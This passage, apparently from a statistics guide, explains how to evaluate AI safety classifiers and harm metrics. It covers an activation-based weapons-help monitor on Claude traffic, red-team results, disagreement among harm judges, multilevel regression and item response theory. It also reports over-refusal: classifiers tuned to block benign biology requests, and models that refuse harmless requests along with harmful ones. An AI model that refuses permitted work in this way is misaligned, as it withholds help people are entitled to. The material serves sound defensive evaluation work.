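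Cunningham and colleagues report much better figures for a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector that uses little compute monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity during every conversation and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the completion together with its prompt. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the detector passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version.

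Fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the detector forwarded ended in a refusal. Such low precision is acceptable because a false alarm only requires some extra computation.

The 0.05% is a flag rate, but because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be noticeably higher. It can be this low even though the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* performed near chance. Most of Anthropic's traffic has nothing to do with weapons and is easy to classify as harmless, while those judges were tested only on responses that another judge had already misjudged or flagged.

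We can't calculate the system's precision from its flag rate alone. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every one, its precision would be 20%. If one in 100,000 were harmful, its precision would be at most 2%. Cunningham and colleagues don't give a true positive rate on real traffic, which would require labels for exchanges that the system let through. They report that red-teamers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but we can't calculate a true positive rate from it without knowing how many of those attempts would have produced harmful answers without the classifier.

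The 0.05% does not apply to Anthropic's later models either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In August, the company retrained the model's biology classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests rerouted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also reports that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

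An 85% cut in flags could be a large improvement or just a more lenient threshold. If the filter in the worked case went from 1,095 flags to 164 and still caught the same 95 harmful completions, its precision would rise from 8.7% to 58%. If it caught only half of those 95, its precision would still rise to about 29%, but the number of harmful completions it missed would grow from 5 to about 52. Anthropic states that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't give a true positive rate, which would distinguish these cases.

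### Disagreement over what counts as harmful

A classifier could also have quite different false positive rates depending on whether the evaluator labels requests by company policy or by actual harm. Anthropic deliberately blocks Fable 5 from helping with virology and toxicology because the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's question, it has followed that policy, but an evaluator labeling for actual harm would count a false positive.

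Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. They ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses to adversarial prompts, and one of the researchers labeled every response. All eight evaluators agreed that 918 responses were not successful attacks and that 10 were. The evaluators disagreed on the other 112, about a ninth of the total, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the researcher labeled successful.

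The published counts give the following rates for four of the evaluators, taking the researcher's labels as correct.

| Evaluator | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 69% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 60% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 22% |

Overall accuracy would hide these differences. An evaluator that called every response harmless would be right 95% of the time.

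Some of the disagreements come from different definitions, and others are mistakes. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. It also flagged 34 harmless responses from Llama 3, of which 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It apparently reacted to the alarming words in the refusals, as the invented danger-word score did.

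Changing the cutoff changes the result, even when the judgments are identical. Wan and colleagues found an attack success rate of 4.6% when they counted every response that a judge had graded 3 or more out of 5, and 1.3% when they counted only the 5s. People also apply different standards. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would fail, while the reader in Riegler and colleagues' study required usable steps.

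Mistakes in the labels limit how accurate any metric can appear, especially when harm is rare. If 100 of 10,000 completions are harmful, and labelers recognize all 100 but also mislabel 1% of the harmless ones, they will label 199 completions as harmful, 99 of them by mistake. A perfect filter would flag only the 100 harmful completions, so its measured true positive rate would be about 50% and its AUROC about 0.75. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the filter misses half the harmful completions.

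A second person can remove most of these mistakes by checking only the 199 completions labeled harmful. If the two people make independent errors, only about one of the 99 mistakes will remain. But checking the labels again won't settle a disagreement about the definition of harm. If people disagree about it, the evaluator should write down each definition and report the metric's error rates separately for each.

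A conclusion is more convincing if it holds when the labels change. In the study by Luo and colleagues, a second judge accepted only 14 of the 27 successes that Llama Guard had found. With the second judge's labels, the AUROC of the readout trained on outcomes fell from 0.930 to 0.883, while the original score's AUROC stayed at 0.220.

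## Fit and read a multilevel model

A multilevel model can measure both ranking and detection in one regression fitted to all the labeled completions. It estimates how strongly scores predict harm across models, across prompts, and across repeated answers to the same prompt. It also accounts for which completions share a model or a prompt, instead of treating them as independent.

### Building the regression

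Harm labels are yes or no, so the regression predicts the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 1% has −4.6. Any log-odds value converts back to a probability between 0% and 100%. The simplest version is

log-odds of harm = a + b × score

This has a single slope, b, for all purposes. To get separate slopes, the analyst splits each score into three parts:

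score = model's mean + (prompt's mean − model's mean) + (score − prompt's mean)

Here the prompt's mean is the average score of one model's answers to that prompt. Suppose a model averages 0.40, its answers to one prompt average 0.55, and one of those answers scores 0.50. The three parts are 0.40, +0.15 and −0.05. Giving each part its own slope produces

log-odds of harm = a + b_model × model's mean + b_prompt × (prompt's mean − model's mean) + b_sample × (score − prompt's mean)

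| Slope | Question it answers | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| b_model | Are models with higher average scores more harmful? | Which model to release |
| b_prompt | Does a model do more harm on prompts where its answers score higher? | Which prompts to investigate or block |
| b_sample | Among one model's answers to one prompt, are the higher-scoring ones more harmful? | Which of several answers to show |

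The engineer's filter depends on b_prompt and b_sample, so a large b_model doesn't improve it. With only one answer per prompt, the analyst can't separate b_prompt from b_sample.

The last terms are random effects, which are shifts in log-odds shared by all observations in a group. There is one for each model, one for each prompt and one for each pairing of a model with a prompt. The regression treats each of these three kinds as draws from a normal distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution. These spreads are the variance components used earlier to plan the study, now on the log-odds scale.

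If some prompts raise both scores and harm in every model, b_prompt combines the metric's ability to find generally dangerous prompts with its ability to find prompts that are dangerous for a particular model. Adding each prompt's average score over all models as another predictor separates the two abilities.

### Where the split comes from

The economist Yair Mundlak introduced this way of separating the levels in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data* (1978), for data that follow the same people or firms over time. He proposed keeping the raw variable and adding each unit's average as a second variable. A random-effects regression then gives the same within-unit slope as a regression with a separate constant for every unit, as Baltagi and Wansbeek explain in *The Basics of the Mundlak and Chamberlain Projections* (2025).

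For a safety metric, Mundlak's version of the model is the equation used earlier for Firebaugh's condition. The engineer can estimate its coefficient c from labeled completions.

Later writers replaced the raw variable with its deviation from the average. According to *A New View on Panel Econometrics* (2015), one equation then gives both slopes directly. *Explaining Fixed Effects* (Bell and Jones, 2014) argues that researchers should stop treating separate constants as the default, because a random-effects model with Mundlak's term gives the same within-unit estimate and more. *Fixed and random effects models* (Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, 2019) recommends starting all multilevel analyses with the version that uses deviations. The two versions fit equally well, and simple arithmetic converts one into the other.

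### What an undivided score estimates

If the analyst leaves the score whole, the regression has to compromise between levels. In a balanced linear model without random effects, Bell and colleagues show that the compromise is an average weighted by the share of score variance at each level. Suppose 20% of the variance lies between models, the slope between models is 2.0, and the slope within them is 0.1. The pooled slope is

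0.20 × 2.0 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.48

This figure is nearly five times the slope within models and about a quarter of the slope between them, so it is wrong for both purposes.

Adding a random effect for each model changes how the regression weights the between-model and within-model slopes, but it still combines them into one. Each slope's weight is its precision, which is one divided by its squared standard error. If the standard errors are 0.5 between models and 0.05 within them, the weights are 4 and 400, and the combined slope is about 0.12. That is close to the true slope for detection, but a reader who took it as evidence about ranking would conclude that the metric barely distinguishes models.

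Bell and colleagues suggest testing whether the two slopes are equal before combining them. With few models the test has little power, so a safety evaluator should keep the slopes separate even when the difference isn't significant.

### Slopes that vary by model

So far, b_prompt and b_sample are each the same for every model. But a metric may work on one model and fail on another, as several judges did. A varying slope, also called a random slope, gives each model its own value, and the regression estimates the average and spread of those values.

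Leaving out this variation makes the average slope look more certain than it is. Bell and colleagues found this in simulations and also describe reanalyses of two published studies. In the first, which linked public debt to slower economic growth, letting the slope vary by country left the average slope at −0.021 but tripled its standard error, from 0.003 to 0.009. In the second, which linked democracy to lower tariffs, the average slope shrank from −0.227 to −0.143, its standard error more than doubled, and the result was found to depend on a single country, Bangladesh. One unusual model among ten could have the same effect on the average slope for a safety metric.

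A multilevel model doesn't take each model's own slope at face value. It pulls the estimate toward the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the simplest case, the model's own data get a weight of

spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

and the average gets the rest. Suppose slopes average 0.5 with a spread of 0.3, and one model's own data give −0.2 with a standard error of 0.6. The weight is 0.09 / 0.45, or 0.2, so the shrunken slope is 0.36. With enough labels to cut the standard error to 0.15, the weight rises to 0.8 and the slope becomes −0.06.

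Shrinkage reduces the typical error over many models, but it can hide a filter's failure on one of them. The shrunken estimate of 0.36 makes the metric look usable for this model, but the model's own labels suggest that the metric ranks worse outputs higher, though there are too few labels to be sure. An evaluator should report both the shrunken estimate and the one from the model's own labels, and collect more labels for that model.

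Harm rates shrink too, and if the regression includes the metric, each model's rate moves toward the one its score predicts. Correlating these shrunken rates with the metric would be circular, because they already depend on it.

### Few models, and models with no observed harm

Five or ten models are too few to estimate well how much models differ, and some fitting methods will estimate a spread of zero. A Bayesian fit combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible beforehand. With so few models, the result can depend largely on the prior for the spread.

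Suppose the typical harm rate is 10%, and people label 50 of one model's completions and find 15 (30%) harmful. Shrinkage lowers the estimate to about 11% if the spread between models is 0.1 in log-odds, but only to about 28% if the spread is 1.

The analyst can choose between such priors by converting them into harm rates. If the typical rate is 10%, a spread of 0.1 puts 95% of models between 8% and 12%, which is implausibly narrow for models from different developers. A spread of 1 puts them between 1.5% and 44%. The analyst should choose the prior before seeing the results, then refit with another reasonable prior and report how much the answer changes.

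If a model has no observed harmful completions, its observed log-odds are minus infinity, so a regression with a separate constant for each model has no finite estimate for it. A multilevel model gives a finite estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on the assumed spread of log-odds across models. Suppose the models' log-odds average −3, which is a harm rate of about 5%, and one model has no harmful completions among 250. Its most probable harm rate is about 0.75% if the spread is 1 and 0.28% if the spread is 2. The evaluator should also report the upper limit from the labels alone, which is 1.2%.

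Such a model gives no direct evidence about detection. Any slope that the software prints for it comes almost entirely from the other models.

### Error in the observed means

The regression uses each model's observed average score, which differs from its true mean. This error pulls the estimated slope between models toward the slope within them. The expected estimate is a weighted average of the two slopes, with weight λ on the between-model slope. The Spearman-Brown formula gives λ from the number of scored completions per model and the share of score variance that lies between models. If that share is 20% and the true slopes are 2.0 between models and 0.1 within them, the expected estimate is λ × 2.0 + (1 − λ) × 0.1.

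| Scored completions per model | λ | Slope between models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 1.99 |

If the harm labels come from different completions, as in most red-team comparisons, the error pulls the slope toward zero instead.

Arslan (2023), in *Latent group means with brms*, simulated a severe case, with 300 groups of mostly two members each. With a continuous outcome and a true coefficient of 3 on the group's mean, the formula implies an estimate of about 1.7. The error doesn't distort the slope within groups, because deviations from a group's average are uncorrelated with the average. The remedy is to treat the true mean as unknown and estimate it along with the slopes.

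For a safety metric, scoring more completions is usually easier because it requires no labels. The averages should include every scored completion, labeled or not, especially if people labeled more of the high-scoring ones.

### A simulated analysis

An analyst can check whether a regression recovers the right slopes by simulating data in which the slopes are known. *Fixed, Random Effects and Mundlak Machines*, a notebook from the Python statistics library Bambi, has code for a similar exercise. The steps for a safety metric could be as follows.

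1. For each of 20 models, draw a mean score (mean 0, standard deviation 0.45), a random effect (0.5) and a prompt slope (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.3).
2. For each of 100 prompts, draw a random effect (standard deviation 1.0).
3. For each of the 2,000 pairs of model and prompt, draw a score deviation (0.55) and a random effect (0.7).
4. For each pair, draw five sample deviations (0.70), and add the parts to get 10,000 scores.
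5. Calculate each completion's log-odds of harm, using −2.5 for a, 2.0 for b_model and 0.1 for b_sample.
6. Convert the log-odds to a probability, and label the completion harmful with that probability.
7. Discard everything except the scores and labels, calculate the observed means, and fit the regression.

In the notation of lme4 and brms, two packages for the programming language R, the regression is

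```
harm ~ model_mean + prompt_dev + sample_dev
     + (1 + prompt_dev | model) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | model:prompt)
```

The terms in brackets are the random effects, and `1 + prompt_dev | model` gives each model its own constant and its own prompt slope. About 15% of the completions will be harmful. The last two columns below are approximate values calculated from the design, and estimates from any single run would vary around them.

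| Quantity | True value | Estimate to expect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| b_model | 2.00 | 1.97 | 0.27 |
| b_prompt, average over models | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| b_sample | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Spread of prompt slopes | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Spread of model effects | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Spread of prompt effects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Spread of pair effects | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

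This metric ranks models well. When two models' mean scores differ by one standard deviation (0.45), the higher-scoring model has 2.4 times the odds of harm. Among answers to the same prompt, a score one standard deviation higher is associated with only 7% higher odds. The correlation across models would be about 0.86, while the AUROC of the raw score within a typical model would be about 0.55.

The estimated prompt slope is too low because five answers give a poor estimate of a prompt's mean score. The model slope is barely affected because each model's average uses 500 scores. If the score were not split by level, this regression would give a single slope of about 0.26, which is wrong at all three levels.

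Cutting the study to 2,000 labels, with 20 prompts per model, would raise the standard error of b_model slightly, from 0.27 to about 0.30, because most of its uncertainty comes from having only 20 models. The standard error of b_sample would more than double, to about 0.12, and the estimate would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

### Predicting a new model

Suppose a new model has a mean score of 0.45 on the same prompts. Its predicted log-odds of harm on a typical prompt are −2.5 + 1.97 × 0.45 = −1.61, a probability of 17%. Its average harm rate over all the prompts is higher, about 22%, because the most dangerous prompts raise the average by more than the safest ones lower it.

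The uncertainty has three sources:

- the new model's own random effect, with a standard deviation of about 0.5
- error in the estimated constant, about 0.12
- error in the slope, 0.27 × 0.45, or about 0.12

Together they give a standard deviation of about 0.53 and a 95% interval for the harm rate of roughly 11% to 39%. Many programs can also print an interval that omits the random effect, here about 17% to 26%. That narrower interval is for the average harm rate of all models with this score, and a new model's rate could easily fall outside it.

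The regression can also predict how well the metric will find dangerous prompts in the new model. The average prompt slope is 0.40, but slopes vary between models with a spread of 0.23. The new model's slope therefore has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9 and about a one in 20 chance of being zero or negative. The developer needs labels from the new model to find out whether its slope is positive.

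### HiBayES

Evaluators can use *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, instead of writing such models from scratch. It fits hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results, including those with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Its documentation describes a Python package that works with logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation software.

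In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two subjects. That makes sense if the subjects matter equally, but weighting them equally is a decision about what "overall" should mean, and a simple average of the two percentages would also do it.

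Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional error bars are too narrow. Their comparison is unfair because it compares 95% intervals with single standard errors. The ordinary 95% interval for the coding score is 44% to 50%, almost the same as the HiBayES interval of 44% to 49%. With this much data on each subject, the hierarchical model adds little precision.

The advantages of a multilevel model are clearer with sparse or irregular data. Luettgau and colleagues tested four AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, and found that a model usually solved a task on every attempt or on none. A standard binomial model predicts too few such results, so they used a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from a distribution that can concentrate near 0% and 100%. This model scored better on a criterion that estimates how well a statistical model would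 predict new data. Harm labels often follow the same pattern, because AI models refuse most harmful prompts every time.

Several of the published examples use a prior that makes spreads of around 0.1 in log-odds typical, which needs care in safety work. The coding and reasoning scores differ by 1.8. Thousands of answers were enough to outweigh the prior, but 50 labels per model might not be.

Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. By this rule, a model with ten labels could count as equivalent to almost any other because its interval is so wide. A better test estimates the difference between the models and checks whether every value in that difference's interval is small enough to ignore.

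The published examples concern capability, and Luettgau and colleagues list predicting red-team results from automated evaluations as future work. A follow-up, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), uses similar models to decide when an evaluator has collected enough data to reach the required precision. A safety evaluator would have to set a precision target for detection as well as for averages.

### Item response theory

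Item response theory, developed for educational tests, models how test-takers and questions interact. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, an August 2026 paper by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, treats language models as the test-takers and safety prompts as the questions. The probability that a model responds safely is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's latent safety ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. If a prompt has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 respond safely 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 38%, 50% and 62%.

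If every prompt had the same discrimination, this would be a multilevel model with effects for models and prompts but no metric score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varies about tenfold across the prompts within each benchmark.

Researchers collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. Among the 134 models with complete data, three factors explained 77% of the variance between models, compared with 47% for a single factor. They named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A high score for refusal strictness isn't entirely good, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

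Item response theory can also make it possible to rank models with far fewer prompts. A prompt gives the most information about a model when the model has an even chance of responding safely. An adaptive test picks the most informative prompt, updates the model's estimated ability and picks again. On three of the benchmarks, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten prompts chosen this way gave score estimates with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. The advantage shrinks as tests get longer, and with 50 prompts, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

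Priors mattered even with this many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half, found the 25 most discriminating prompts in one half, and re-estimated those prompts' discrimination in the other. On HarmBench, the prompts kept 38% of their apparent discrimination without priors and 76% with them.

The method ranks the safest models with more confidence than the data justify. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on 1,000 red-team prompts, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model that scores 99.9% on those prompts has failed once, so its position at the top depends on one response and the prior, and a single mistake by the judge could move it.

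### Prompts that are useless for ranking

A prompt on which all models behave alike can't help rank them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such prompts, along with any that had no usable answers, reducing their set from 5,255 to 5,067. Spagliardi and colleagues dropped prompts with almost no variance across models. With 29 to 82 models per benchmark, their cutoff removed only prompts on which every model behaved alike.

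For detection, a prompt that every model fails is among the most important in the set. Suppose ten models each answer 100 prompts once. Ten prompts get a harmful completion from every model, 20 get one from half the models, and 70 get none. That makes 200 harmful completions, 100 from each of the first two groups. Dropping the prompts on which all models agree leaves the ranking unchanged but removes half of the harmful completions. A filter that caught every harmful completion on the remaining prompts and none on the dropped ones would appear to have a true positive rate of 100%, when its real rate is 50%.

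Prompts that no model fails supply harmless completions for measuring false positives. An evaluator can therefore use a shortened test that omits these prompts to rank models, but not to test a filter.

### How these fits go wrong

Software will print a table of estimates even when the fit has failed. Bayesian programs usually run several chains, which are separate random searches for plausible parameter values, and the analyst first checks that the chains agree. R-hat measures this agreement and should be very close to 1.00. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would give as much information as the chains do.

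Arslan printed one failed fit in full. For the spread between groups, R-hat was 1.12, and 4,000 draws contained only about as much information as 30 independent ones. The two slope estimates were 0.08 and 0.11, with nearly identical intervals from about −1.5 to 1.7. The likely cause is that the code sets the individual's value equal to the group's mean. Both slopes then multiply the same quantity, so the data determine only their sum.

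| Problem | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Chains haven't settled | R-hat above about 1.01, few effective samples, warnings about divergences | Simplify the model, or write each random effect as its spread times a standard normal variable |
| Two terms carry the same information | Wide intervals for each slope but a narrow one for their sum | Remove or redefine one term |
| A score or group separates harm perfectly | A slope or constant grows without limit, with a huge standard error | Add a mild prior |
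| Too few models to estimate the spread | The spread is zero, or changes a lot with the prior | Report results under several priors, or add models |
| One model drives a slope | The slope changes sharply when that model is left out | Let the slope vary by model |
| Prompts are all-or-nothing | Data simulated from the fit contain too few prompts that always or never fail | Add an effect for each pair, or use a beta-binomial model |

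A regression can pass every check on its chains and still predict badly, because those checks test the calculation, not the assumptions. To test the predictions, the evaluator can leave out each model in turn, refit the regression, and predict the omitted model's harm rate from its scores. With 20 models, about one harm rate should fall outside its 95% prediction interval. If five do, the intervals are too narrow to rely on for the next release.
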